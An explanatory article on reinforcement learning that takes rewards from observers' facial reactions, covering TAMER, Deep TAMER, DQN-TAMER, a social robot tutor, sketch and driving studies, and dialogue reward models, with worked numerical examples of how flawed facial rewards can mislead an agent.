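# Learning rewards from observers' facial reactions to agent behavior

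## Rewards, human feedback and facial reactions

Learning from facial reactions trains an agent (a robot or a program that acts, such as a game player) by using a camera to observe how people react as they watch it. It is a form of interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person provides some or all of the evaluation that a programmer would otherwise have to write into the agent. A facial reaction is a change in a person's facial expression or head pose while they watch or work with the agent.

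A robot arm sorting aluminum cans into a recycling bin passes over a can and picks up another object, and the person across the table frowns. The robot has to work out whether its last action was bad, how bad it was, and whether the frown had anything to do with the robot. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a similar sorting task in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Their robot earned +2 for each can in the bin, −1 for any other object in the bin, and 0 at all other times.

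### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning cuts time into steps. At step $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$ (where the arm and the objects are), takes an action $A_t$ (pick up the nearest object) and receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$. The rule that gives each event or action its number is the reward function. The agent's own rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$: the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Learning means finding the policy with the highest expected return, and Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, define the discounted return as the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ once for every step it lies beyond the next one:

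$$G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1} R_{t+i}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When it is near 0, little beyond the next reward counts, and when it is near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. A value function predicts the discounted total of future rewards, called the return. The state value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

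These quantities differ when the agent picks up the wrong object. Suppose the job has only three actions (pick up, carry, drop) and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Only the drop gives a nonzero reward, so the reward at the moment of the frown is 0. But the action value of picking up the wrong object is $0.9^2 \times (-1) = -0.81$, against $0.9^2 \times 2 = 1.62$ for a can. If the policy picks each one half of the time, the state value beforehand is the average, about 0.41. The action value minus the state value, called the advantage in reinforcement learning, is then about −1.2 for the wrong object. A frown at that moment fits the action value or the advantage well and the immediate reward badly. Anyone designing a method to turn facial reactions into numbers has to decide which quantity to estimate, and this is easy to overlook when the only question seems to be whether the person looks pleased.

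### Explicit and implicit feedback

A programmer can write the reward function for a recycling bin in one line. Many tasks are harder to specify, and Poole and Lee point out that designers can lose part of what they intend when they translate it into rules. For these tasks, human feedback supplies what the rules miss.

Explicit feedback is a signal that someone gives on purpose to tell the agent how well it did, such as a button press. Implicit feedback is information about the agent's performance in behavior that nobody meant as instruction. The literature does not draw this line consistently. Poole and Lee sort mostly by channel: buttons are explicit, while faces, posture and tone of voice are implicit. Cui and colleagues sort by intention, and reserve "implicit" for signals not aimed at explicit communication. (Other researchers have used the same word for what a trainer's silence implies.)

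The two definitions conflict in one common type of experiment, in which a researcher asks a trainer to smile when the agent does well and look sad when it does badly. The smile is implicit feedback if classified by channel but explicit if classified by intention, because the trainer gives it as deliberately as a button press. Intention is the more useful test because it changes what the data contain. A trainer, whose job is to teach the agent, chooses when to make the expression and has agreed with the experimenter what it means, while an observer simply watches. Cui and colleagues told their observers that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes" and said nothing more about how they would use them. To the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first system to attempt learning from people who had no instruction to teach or react.

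Spontaneous reactions are attractive because they take no effort, whereas trainers who give feedback with buttons tend to press them often at first and less later. Cui and colleagues still expect a minute of implicit feedback to carry less information than a minute of explicit feedback. They also warn that people who know a system adapts to faces may start making expressions for it deliberately, which would make the feedback explicit.

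### TAMER: learning to predict a trainer's feedback

Several of the methods that use faces build on an older method that uses keys. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) for a person who watches an agent and presses one key for good and another for bad. The agent has no programmed reward function. It repeats the following loop:

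1. It keeps a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$.
2. When a keypress $h$ arrives, it spreads the press over its recent actions, in proportion to how likely each one is to be the target.
3. It compares the press with what the model predicted and corrects the model.
4. In the next state it takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

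If no press arrives, the agent skips the correction, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied and have stopped.

Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it, so the press directly labels recent behavior and the agent only needs to seek the best immediate feedback. This amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0 and turns reinforcement learning into ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples. At least with a competent trainer, the agent also doesn't need a separate mechanism for trying new actions, because the feedback the model predicts for a bad action falls until another action has a higher prediction.

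Step 2 is credit assignment, working out which earlier action a delayed piece of feedback refers to. Knox and Stone assume a probability density $f(x)$ over the delay $x$ between an action and the press. If a time step began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its credit is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx, \qquad \sum_i c_i = 1$$

Their densities are zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that people cannot respond faster. In Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too quickly for anyone to label single actions, and they used a uniform density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

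In the sorting robot example, that density applies to steps of 0.25 seconds, with a press of −1 at the end of the third step. The density has a height of 1/0.4, so each step's credit is the number of seconds it spends inside the window divided by 0.4. The model has one weight per state-action pair, all starting at zero, and uses a step size of 0.2.

| Action | Seconds before the press | Time inside the window | Credit | New prediction |
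|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass over the can | 0.75 to 0.50 | 0.10 s | 0.250 | −0.050 |
| Grip the wrong object | 0.50 to 0.25 | 0.25 s | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Lift it | 0.25 to 0 | 0.05 s | 0.125 | −0.025 |

The last column follows from the update rule. The agent adds up the features of the three steps, weighted by credit, and predicts 0 from the sum. The error is therefore −1, and each weight changes by 0.2 × (−1) × credit. Gripping gets most of the credit, so its weight falls the most. The next time the robot is in that state, any action it has not tried still has a predicted value of 0, which is higher than the value for gripping. The lift was not at fault, but its weight also falls slightly, and only further presses can correct that.

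Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the simple model with a deep neural network that takes in screen images, and changed the credit rule with it. They compute the same integral but use it to weight a separate squared error for each state-action pair:

$$\ell = c_i\,\bigl[\hat{H}(s_i,a_i) - h\bigr]^2$$

Every recent action now has the full value of the press as its target, and credit determines only how strongly the network is trained toward that target. The delay density is also much wider, uniform from 0.2 to 4 seconds. With the quarter-second steps of the example, one press would affect 16 actions, none with a credit above 0.07. A wide window rarely misses the right action but also assigns credit to many wrong ones, so the agent relies on many presses to average out the errors.

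The approach learns quickly when the trainer is willing. Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. The other learning methods they compared had cleared about five or fewer by then, though some went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Warnell and colleagues used 15 minutes of human feedback to train an agent that outscored people at the Atari game Bowling. Unlike facial reactions, however, the feedback in both studies had an unmistakable time and sign. A camera also produces data continuously, so a method that uses faces instead of keys has to decide when there is any feedback at all.

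### From camera image to numbers

Most methods do not learn from raw video. They first reduce each frame to a short list of measurements, of which three kinds recur.

Facial landmarks are tracked points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth, given as coordinates. The coordinates shift when the person leans or turns, so software usually removes the effects of position, rotation and scale to isolate the movement of the face itself.

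Facial action units are a standard set of codes for single muscle movements. Unit 1 raises the inner brow, unit 4 lowers the brow (most of what people call a frown), and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Cui and colleagues used OpenFace, a free toolkit that estimates whether units are active in each video frame and, for nearly all of them, how strongly.

Head pose is the position and angle of the head relative to the camera. A nod is a movement, so a single pose cannot reveal it. Cui and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the pose, subtracted it from the pose in each new frame, and applied a Fourier transform to the last 50 frames to measure how much of the motion repeats at each speed. Regular up-and-down motion then shows up as a nod and side-to-side motion as a shake, wherever the person sits.

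A camera can pick up facial reactions without facing the person. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) put a neckband with two infrared cameras on 30 people who watched videos of robots and humans making mistakes. A neural network used the images of the chin and cheeks to estimate three head angles and 52 values for facial movements, such as how far the jaw is open. The researchers also filmed the same people from the front and extracted 49 OpenFace features for action units, gaze and pose. Models that used the neckband data detected reactions to errors better than models that used the OpenFace features, particularly when their training data included the same person. The researchers dropped two participants because their large earrings shook and disturbed the image.

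Cui and colleagues note that many natural reactions are micro-expressions lasting less than half a second, or fewer than 15 frames at their camera's 30 frames a second, and that systems trained on posed or exaggerated expressions often miss them. Even perfect measurement would capture only muscle movements, so a high value for unit 12 would show that the lip corners went up but not why.

### Meaning, timing and cause

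The most obvious difficulty is that the same expression can mean different things. A smile can accompany satisfaction, amusement or frustration, and the same person may use it differently in different company. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 39 interactions with 49 people. They sometimes made the robot fail deliberately, for instance by having it brew without a cup. People laughed at 35% of the 43 errors, but they also laughed outside the errors in 33% of the interactions. A laugh alone is therefore poor evidence of an error. The percentages don't give the odds that a laugh signals an error, because the first is a share of errors and the second is a share of interactions.

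A learner must also work out which event the person reacted to. TAMER's delay densities assume that feedback follows the action by at least 0.2 seconds, but spontaneous reactions can come earlier because people anticipate events. Cui and colleagues found that reactions were likely to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. If a person frowns as the gripper drifts toward the wrong object, the frown comes before the mistake, and a density that starts at 0.2 seconds would attribute it to whatever the arm was doing earlier. Reactions can also come several actions late. If a coffee robot leaves out the capsule, a customer may notice nothing until the cup fills with hot water.

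Something other than the agent may also have caused the reaction. In the hallway, people reacted to other people, phones and their surroundings as well as to the robot, and groups produced more signals, both relevant and irrelevant. Laboratory studies mostly avoid this problem by seating one person alone in front of the agent. Credit assignment does not filter out irrelevant reactions. Because the credits must sum to 1, the TAMER rule spreads a smile at a text message over the agent's recent actions just as it would a smile at the agent.

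Better cameras can help with the timing of a reaction, and a quiet room can help identify its cause, but its meaning has to come from outside the face. The simplest method is a rule set by the designer, such as counting happy as +1 and sad as −1. A second approach records people's faces during a task, trains a model to predict when they would smile, and steers the agent toward those situations. A user's occasional button presses can also supply the meaning if the agent learns which expressions tend to precede them. Similarly, a trainer's keypresses can each label a clip of the trainer's face at that moment. An experimenter who has fixed the reward for every event in advance can match observers' faces to those known rewards without using buttons.

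## Rules that turn an expression directly into a reward

The designer decides in advance how to convert facial reactions into rewards. Software analyzes the camera image and outputs a label, such as "happy", or a score, such as how pleasant the expression looks on a scale from −100 to 100. A fixed rule turns that output into a reward, and the agent learns from it while the person is still watching. This design needs no data on which expressions go with which outcomes, but the agent cannot correct the rule if it is wrong for a particular person or kind of event.

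How much a designer has to guess when turning an expression into a reward depends on the agent's job. If a robot sorts cans, an observer's smile is at best evidence that the sorting is going well. But laughter is more or less the result a joke-telling robot was built to produce, so rewarding it takes very little guesswork.

### Adding a smile to the task's reward

Broekens (2007), in *Affect and Learning*, had people watch a simulated robot learn its way through a small maze to a patch of food. The food gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. A smile from the observer added 2 to the robot's reward for that step, a fearful face subtracted 2, and a neutral face changed nothing. A milder version used 0.5 instead of 2. Broekens compares the setup to a parent whose face encourages or discourages a child.

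The software located the face using nine blue stickers on the nose, eyebrows and mouth. Each person first posed neutral, happy and frightened expressions, and the software stored where the stickers sat relative to the nose. During training, it compared the current positions with the three stored sets and picked the closest. Broekens reports that this worked almost perfectly if people kept their heads in about the same position. Fitting the system to each face accounts for differences in how people smile, but it also means that these people were trainers giving explicit feedback.

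The robot used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the action value $Q(s,a)$ and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma\,Q(s') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $Q(s')$ is its estimated value, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Broekens set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to 0.99, so each new target was $r + 0.99\,Q(s')$. He trained a neural network toward this target for each of the robot's five movements. Because the smile was part of $r$, its effect spread backward to earlier steps just as the value of the food did.

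This can go wrong because Q-learning adds up future rewards. A robot that circled forever in front of a smiling person would collect 2 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, those rewards would total 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, twenty times the value of the food. Broekens's version avoided this by keeping each Q-learning target between the current reward and the value of the next state, which limits the value of circling to 2. He introduced the limit because environments with loops cause trouble when the discount factor is close to 1.

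The limit also makes smiles count for less than fearful faces when the learned values are high. Suppose the robot has learned that the next state is worth 6. With a neutral face, the target is 0.99 × 6 = 5.94. A smile would raise it to 7.94, but the limit cuts it back to 6, while a fearful face lowers it to 3.94. The smile therefore adds only 0.06 and the fearful face subtracts 2, although the designer gave both rewards the same size. Early in training, when the next state is still worth 0, a smile adds the full 2.

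Broekens writes that after two hours of smiling at a screen, a person has "burning eyes and painful facial muscles". He therefore accepted expressions in only a few of the 200 trials in a run, each of which was one search for the food. Within those trials, he accepted them only while the robot was in one particular cell of the maze, where he slowed the simulation to one action per second.

| Reward for a face | Trials with facial feedback | Learned substitute afterward | Advantage after the person stopped |
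|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 20 to 30 | No | Faded |
| ±2 | 20 to 25 | No | Faded |
| ±2 | 29 to 45 | Yes | Remained |

In all three versions, the robot reached the food in fewer steps while the person was helping (averaged over 15 runs) than without a person (averaged over 200 runs). The learned substitute in the third version was another neural network that the robot trained to predict the person's reward from the current state. After trial 45, its predictions replaced feedback from the person's real face, much as TAMER's model replaces the trainer. However, the third version also had the longest period of real feedback, so the substitute may not fully explain the lasting advantage.

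Broekens does not state how many people provided the expressions, and he did not compare faces with any other source of the same reward values. He acknowledges that a button would have worked just as well for the robot, and he expects nobody to be surprised that a reward halfway to the food speeds up learning. He argues for using faces because people already express approval with them, and because pressing buttons in front of a mobile robot would be awkward. The experiment demonstrates that a posed expression can provide a useful reward in real time, but leaves open whether an unposed one can.

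### Keeping the face separate from the task

Adding a value for a facial expression to the current reward assumes that the person is reacting to the current step. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when that assumption fails. They argue that earlier experiments idealized human feedback. People can reliably give only good-or-bad judgments, respond late, often don't respond at all, and leave before the agent has finished learning. If the feedback comes from natural expressions, the software will also sometimes misread them.

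Their agent trains two models and never mixes the data. One is a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning with a deep neural network, which learns $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ from the task's rewards. The other is Deep TAMER, which learns $\hat{H}(s,a)$ from the person's feedback. The agent combines them only when it chooses an action:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \bigl[\alpha_q\,\hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h\,\hat{H}(s,a)\bigr]$$

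Both weights start at 1, and the agent multiplies the person's weight, $\alpha_h$, by 0.9999 at every step. This weight falls to 0.37 after 10,000 steps and below 0.01 after 50,000, so the person guides early exploration while the task's own reward determines the final policy. A late or mistaken smile can mislead the agent for a while, but it never enters the targets from which $\hat{Q}$ learns.

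To test this under controlled conditions, Arakawa and colleagues replaced the person with a program. In an 8-by-8 maze, the program gave +1 whenever a move brought the agent closer to the goal, measured in grid squares, and −1 otherwise. In a second task, a taxi had to pick up a passenger before driving to the destination, so the right direction changed after the pickup. The program's feedback arrived in the same step 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The researchers deliberately had the agent assume, wrongly, that all three delays were equally likely, because a real designer wouldn't know the true delays either.

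The results for each condition are averages over 30 runs, excluding the extremes. In the maze without delays, a DQN that simply added the feedback to its reward learned faster than one that ignored the feedback. With delays, that advantage disappeared. Deep TAMER alone did particularly badly when feedback was rare, and it stopped improving when the feedback ended after 30 episodes. DQN-TAMER was the most robust to delayed and infrequent feedback and kept improving after the feedback ended. In all of these tests, the feedback came from a program that applied a fixed standard, not from facial expressions.

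Arakawa and colleagues used facial expressions only in a final demonstration, with a small robot car in a physical maze. A neural network sorted the person's expression into eight categories. Happiness counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness each counted as −1. The paper gives no value for neutral or surprised faces. About 15% of the classifier's readings had the wrong sign, but the researchers report that the car still learned the maze well. They ran no comparison without facial feedback and do not say how many people took part.

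Deep TAMER should tolerate some misread expressions because it minimizes squared error, so its prediction for an action settles near the average of the feedback for that action. If a good action should earn +1 and the classifier flips the sign at random 15% of the time, the average is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. A bad action, which should earn −1, averages −0.70. The agent needs more feedback to find these averages, but it still ranks the actions correctly. This holds only when the errors are random. A classifier that regularly mistakes one person's resting face for anger would push every average in the same direction, and more feedback would not help.

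### A laugh at a failure

A rule can also assign the wrong reward when the classifier reads the expression correctly. Suppose the can-sorting robot drops its owner's coffee mug into the recycling bin and the owner laughs. The classifier correctly reports a happy face, so the rule assigns a positive reward to the robot's mistake.

The damage depends on where the number is used. In this example, the sorting task's rewards are still +2 for a can and −1 for anything else. The round ends as soon as the robot drops something, the owner always laughs at the mug, and a can gets a neutral face, which counts as no feedback. The table gives the value the agent would eventually assign to each action, using the numbers from the two systems above. Leaving the mug on the table is worth 0 in every case.

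| How the agent uses the face | Mug in the bin, owner laughs | Can in the bin, neutral face |
|---|---|---|
| Adds ±0.5 to the task's reward | −0.5 | 2 |
| Adds ±2 to the task's reward | 1 | 2 |
| Learns from the face alone, at ±1 | 1 | 0 |
| DQN-TAMER, at the start weights | 0 | 2 |
| DQN-TAMER, after 10,000 steps | −0.63 | 2 |

With a reward of 0.5 for the smile, the robot still learns to leave the mug alone. With a reward of 2, it goes for the cans first and then bins the mug, because a reward of 1 is better than none. The agent that learns from the face alone comes to prefer mugs to cans. DQN-TAMER is undecided about the mug at first but avoids it later, as the weight on the person's feedback shrinks.

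In every row where the robot gets the mug right, the task's programmed reward corrects the reward from the facial expression. But programmed rewards are often incomplete. Without the −1 penalty for binning a mug, the robot would learn to bin mugs from even the smallest smile.

Even if the owner laughs only seven times out of ten and looks annoyed the other three, the average feedback is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, which is still praise. With the car robot's 15% error rate, it would fall to +0.28. A more accurate classifier would make this problem worse because it would detect the misleading smiles more reliably. This case is plausible, given how often people laughed at the hallway coffee robot's errors.

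As future work, Broekens mentions that the robot could avoid this problem by treating the expression as part of what it observes, with no reward attached, and learning what the expression predicts. It might then find that this owner's laugh tends to come before a penalty.

### When pleasing the person is the task

Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children’s Second Language Skills*, used a fixed rule in a setting where an expression's meaning is less in doubt. Their robot, Tega, is furry and about the size of a teddy bear. It sat across a table from a child aged three to five, and the two played a tablet game about a trip to Spain. A cartoon toucan on the tablet taught the Spanish words. Tega acted as a companion and learned how to react to the child, with excitement, a laugh, a look of frustration, a yawn or nothing at all.

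A phone next to the robot ran Affdex, commercial software that estimates two quantities from the face. Valence, how positive or negative the child's feeling seems to be, runs from −100 to 100, and engagement runs from 0 to 100. The robot's reward was a weighted sum of the two:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{\text{valence} + 100}{2} + 0.6\,\text{engagement}$$

One point of engagement adds as much to the reward as three points of valence, even though the weights are nearly equal, because the formula halves the valence term. A cheerful child who pays moderate attention (valence 40, engagement 40) yields a reward of 52. An absorbed but unhappy child (valence −40, engagement 90) yields 66. Someone has to choose these weights, and a robot trained with different ones might learn to behave differently.

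Tega learned with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the value of the action the agent takes next. Its table had 24 states, which combined coarse levels of valence and engagement with whether the child had touched the tablet in the last five seconds and whether the last answer was right. With seven possible reactions, the robot had 168 values to learn. The table's starting values mostly led the robot to mirror the child's mood. The robot was set to try a random reaction 75% of the time in the first session and 25% by the third.

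The study ran for two months in three preschool classrooms. Of the 34 children, 27 completed at least three sessions. Gordon and colleagues excluded nine of these, who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken directions. Of the remaining 18, nine had the learning robot and nine had a robot that kept its starting table throughout. From the first session to the last, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the fixed one, each with a standard error of 6. This difference in change was statistically significant (p = 0.0251), but the groups did not differ significantly in either the first or the last session.

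This is better evidence than the maze experiments offer, since it has real faces, a comparison group and a measured difference. But it is fragile. With nine children in a group, one or two unusual ones could shift the averages considerably. Gordon and colleagues chose valence as the outcome after an analysis of the same study had found that the robot's gestures mostly changed valence. The only significant change in engagement was a drop after the robot yawned. Yet engagement made up the larger part of the reward, so much of the robot's learning targeted something it could barely influence.

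It is also unclear whether learning produced the difference. The robot's table was still changing after seven sessions of a few minutes each. Random choices alone would have made the nine final tables differ, even with identical children, though Gordon and colleagues take the large differences as a sign that the robot had adapted to each child. A robot that tries things at random is also more varied than one that follows a fixed table, and small children may simply enjoy variety. A third group, with a robot that varied its reactions without learning, would have distinguished the effect of learning from the effect of variety.

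The rule is easier to defend here than in the maze. If the aim is a child who looks happy and attentive, the reward measures that aim about as directly as a camera can, and a misplaced laugh doesn't reward a mistake in some separate task. The rule is harder to defend when the designer wants more than a pleasant expression. Tega was a tutor's companion, meant to keep children cheerful so that they would learn more Spanish. The children did learn some of the words, mainly those that came up most often, but Gordon and colleagues do not compare the two groups on this. Their reward also gave no credit for right answers, so a robot could score well by entertaining a child who learned nothing.

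The level of a child's valence is also a rough guide to the robot's behavior because it partly reflects the mood the child arrived in. A child in a good mood produces high rewards whatever the robot does, and the robot may attribute those rewards to its most recent reactions. Rewarding the change in valence after each reaction would remove most of that effect, but it would create a smaller problem, since a child whose valence is already high can't show much of a rise.

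Other teams have built similar robots for children. Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) worked on early literacy in *A Model-Free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*. Leite, Pereira and colleagues (2012) made a chess companion that adapts its empathic responses to each child's preferences. It estimates how the child feels from both visual features and features of the task. The task features could matter a good deal in chess, because a child may smile after capturing the robot's queen but also, with some embarrassment, after losing their own. A rule that used only the face would reward the robot equally in both cases.

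## Models that predict how a viewer's face would react

With a fixed rule, someone has to be in front of the camera for as long as the agent is learning from faces. Alternatively, researchers can record people once, train a model to predict their expressions from what they were looking at, and then train the agent to produce things that the model predicts will get better reactions.

This predictor takes a drawing, a view of the road or a sentence as input and estimates the facial expression it would produce. This is the reverse of a mapping that takes the face as input. Someone still has to decide which expressions count as good.

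### Sketches that people smile at

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used this approach to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that learned to draw from a large collection of people's doodles. It represents each drawing as a list of 128 numbers, $z$, and can turn such a list back into pen strokes. Given a list of random numbers, it draws a new cat or crab, which may be recognizable or a scribble.

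The researchers used ratings from seven people in a pilot to decide which expressions would count as good in everyone else. The seven looked at a total of 30 sketches and rated their quality while a webcam recorded them. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). The software's "concentration" is roughly a frown, and viewers may frown at a bad sketch because they are trying to work out what it shows.

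Next, 28 people viewed 334 sketches in a web app. The software measured the intensity of each expression relative to that person's own average, so a naturally stern face did not count against every drawing. Training then had two stages. First, a predictor $D(z)$ learned to estimate the value of the viewer's reaction from the sketch's 128 numbers. Then a second network, the generator $G$, learned to change a random $z$ into a new list $z'$ with a higher predicted value, by minimizing

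$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\log D(z'), \qquad z' = G(z)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the predicted value is 0.5 and 0.22 when it is 0.8. A gate inside the generator controls how much of the original $z$ it replaces. Sketch RNN stays the same and draws from the improved $z$.

The predictor was trained on only 63 to 69 reactions for each kind of object, so even a weighted sum of the 128 numbers could have fitted all of them exactly, noise included. The method therefore has to be judged by how new viewers reacted. Jaques and colleagues compared the new model with unmodified Sketch RNN in two double-blind tests. In the first, 76 people viewed 536 sketches, and all four expressions shifted in the intended direction, though only the shifts in amusement and sadness were significant. In the second, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches and preferred the new model's 2,843 times to 1,770, or 62% of the time.

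That is a real improvement, though the statistical test treated every choice as independent, even though each person made dozens. It's less certain that the facial reactions caused it. The generator might have improved by moving toward more typical drawings, and a control trained on shuffled reactions would have ruled this out. The researchers also saw people smile at the idea of an AI drawing or at their own image on the webcam, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble.

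A larger study found a much weaker link between smiles and quality. In *FERGI*, Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023) recorded 33 people as they viewed 2,827 pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion had made from prompts the participants wrote. Raised lip corners (action unit 12) had a correlation of only 0.08 with a picture's rating. Their correlation with the rating's distance from the middle of the scale was higher, at 0.14, so people smiled at some pictures because they were strikingly bad. A lowered brow was more informative, with a correlation of −0.18 with the rating.

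Feng and colleagues trained a network to judge from a viewer's face which of two pictures the viewer preferred. When tested on people whose data was not used in training, it was right 59.35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three existing models that score a picture from the prompt and the image reached 65.80% together, and adding facial information raised this to 68.64%. Such judgments could label training data for an image generator, though the study did not train one, and someone would have to view each new picture.

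### Steering toward a predicted smile

Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, recorded people doing the task themselves. Five experienced drivers steered a simulated vehicle around a maze of walls and ramps for an average of 11 minutes each, with no instruction except to explore. OpenFace estimated the probability of a smile in each of about 64,000 frames. The drivers were reacting to their own driving, so their smiles are not evaluations of an agent.

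The researchers chose smiles because earlier psychological work links smiles to positive feelings and positive feelings to curiosity. They then trained a neural network to predict the probability of a smile from the view ahead, without collecting any ratings.

The car already had a driving policy. Another network had learned from 50,000 images to copy a human driver, and it gave a probability $f(x,a)$ to each of five steering angles $a$ in view $x$. Zadok and colleagues added the predicted smile $h(x,a)$ for the view in each direction, multiplied by a weight $w$:

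$$a_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_a \bigl[f(x,a) + w\,h(x,a)\bigr]$$

They set $w$ to 6. Suppose the driving policy gives straight ahead 0.6 and a right turn 0.3, while the predicted smile probabilities are 0.03 and 0.09. The totals are 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78 and 0.3 + 0.54 = 0.84, so the car turns right. The rule scores only the next action and does not estimate the return.

Each policy drove for 2,000 seconds and restarted at a random point after every crash. One baseline added a reward that McDuff and Kapoor had built to imitate the body's fight-or-flight response.

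| Policy | Seconds before a crash | Area per drive (m²) | Area per second (m²) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | 7.6 | 108 | 14.2 | 230 |
| Straight ahead | 8.3 | 115 | 13.9 | 206 |
| Copy of a human driver | 52.9 | 727 | 13.8 | 38 |
| Copy plus fight-or-flight reward | 87.6 | 953 | 10.9 | 23 |
| Copy plus predicted smile | 79.8 | 1,059 | 13.3 | 27 |

Compared with the plain copy, the car with the smile model drove 51% longer before crashing and covered 46% more ground per drive. It covered slightly less ground per second, so the whole gain in area came from crashing less often. This fits a simpler explanation than curiosity, which is that people smiled more when there was open space ahead and the network learned to detect open space. A comparison with a reward for visible free space would have tested this. The researchers also chose the weight by running the same driving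 test with a range of values, which may have slightly inflated the result.

Their larger aim was to collect useful images. They trained a general vision network on the car's footage, then adapted it to other tasks, such as labeling the parts of a scene. On that task, the smile-guided car needed about half as many drives as the plain copy to reach the same error. But each drive was about 1.5 times as long, so it needed only about a quarter less driving time.

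### Language models and listeners' faces

Video calls supply recorded reactions on a much larger scale. The CANDOR dataset contains 1,656 conversations between people, lasting about half an hour on average, after which the participants rated how positive they had felt. This gives one rating for a whole conversation, but training a chatbot normally requires a score for each utterance. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used the listener's face to help divide the rating among the utterances.

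Their reward model $r_\theta$ takes in only the text of the conversation so far, $s_t$, and the next utterance, $a_t$. It learns from two errors at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(R - \sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\bigr)^2\Bigr] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(r_{\text{face}} - r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The first term makes the scores of all the utterances add up to the listener's rating, $R$. The second term pulls each score toward $r_{\text{face}}$, which is 1 if the listener's face looked positive and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. A designer still sets the rule for turning faces into scores, but the researchers applied it to recordings, and the finished reward model needs only text.

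They then trained Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta, to produce replies $a$ that the reward model scores highly:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_\theta(s,a)\bigr] - \beta\,D_{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\bigr)$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the trained policy $\pi$ moves away from the original model $\pi_0$. Crowd workers read conversations with replies from several models and marked which replies met each criterion.

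*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaced the rule for faces with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The model received the transcript, the listener's rating, and a text description of the listener's expressions, nods, gaze and voice, and was told to divide the rating among the speaker's utterances. When one speaker asked whether the other had finished college, the model gave the question a neutral or slightly positive score without the description and a clearly negative score with it. A text-only reward model then learned to reproduce the scores, and the rest of the training was as before.

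The table gives the percentage of times workers marked each model for positivity or said they would talk to it again. The two tests compared different sets of models, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Source of the reward | Positivity, 2024 | Talk again, 2024 | Positivity, 2025 | Talk again, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | 26.7 | 28.0 | 22.0 | 16.3 |
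| Face only | 25.3 | 26.0 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Rating only | 16.3 | 11.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Rating and face, by rule | 44.3 | 41.7 | 25.7 | 23.3 |
| Rating, divided by o3-mini | – | – | 25.3 | 20.0 |
| Rating, face, gaze and voice, divided by o3-mini | – | – | 23.3 | 21.3 |

On these conversations, the model trained only on facial reactions in the 2025 test scored below the original on all nine criteria. (On a separate set of emotional-support conversations, it scored above the original on eight, though only the gain in fluency was statistically significant.) Training only on ratings did even worse. Lee and colleagues found that a reward model trained this way gave nearly every utterance the same score, which leaves a chatbot little to learn from. Combining the two worked because facial reactions distinguished one utterance from another, while the rating kept the total in line with what the listener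 had reported.

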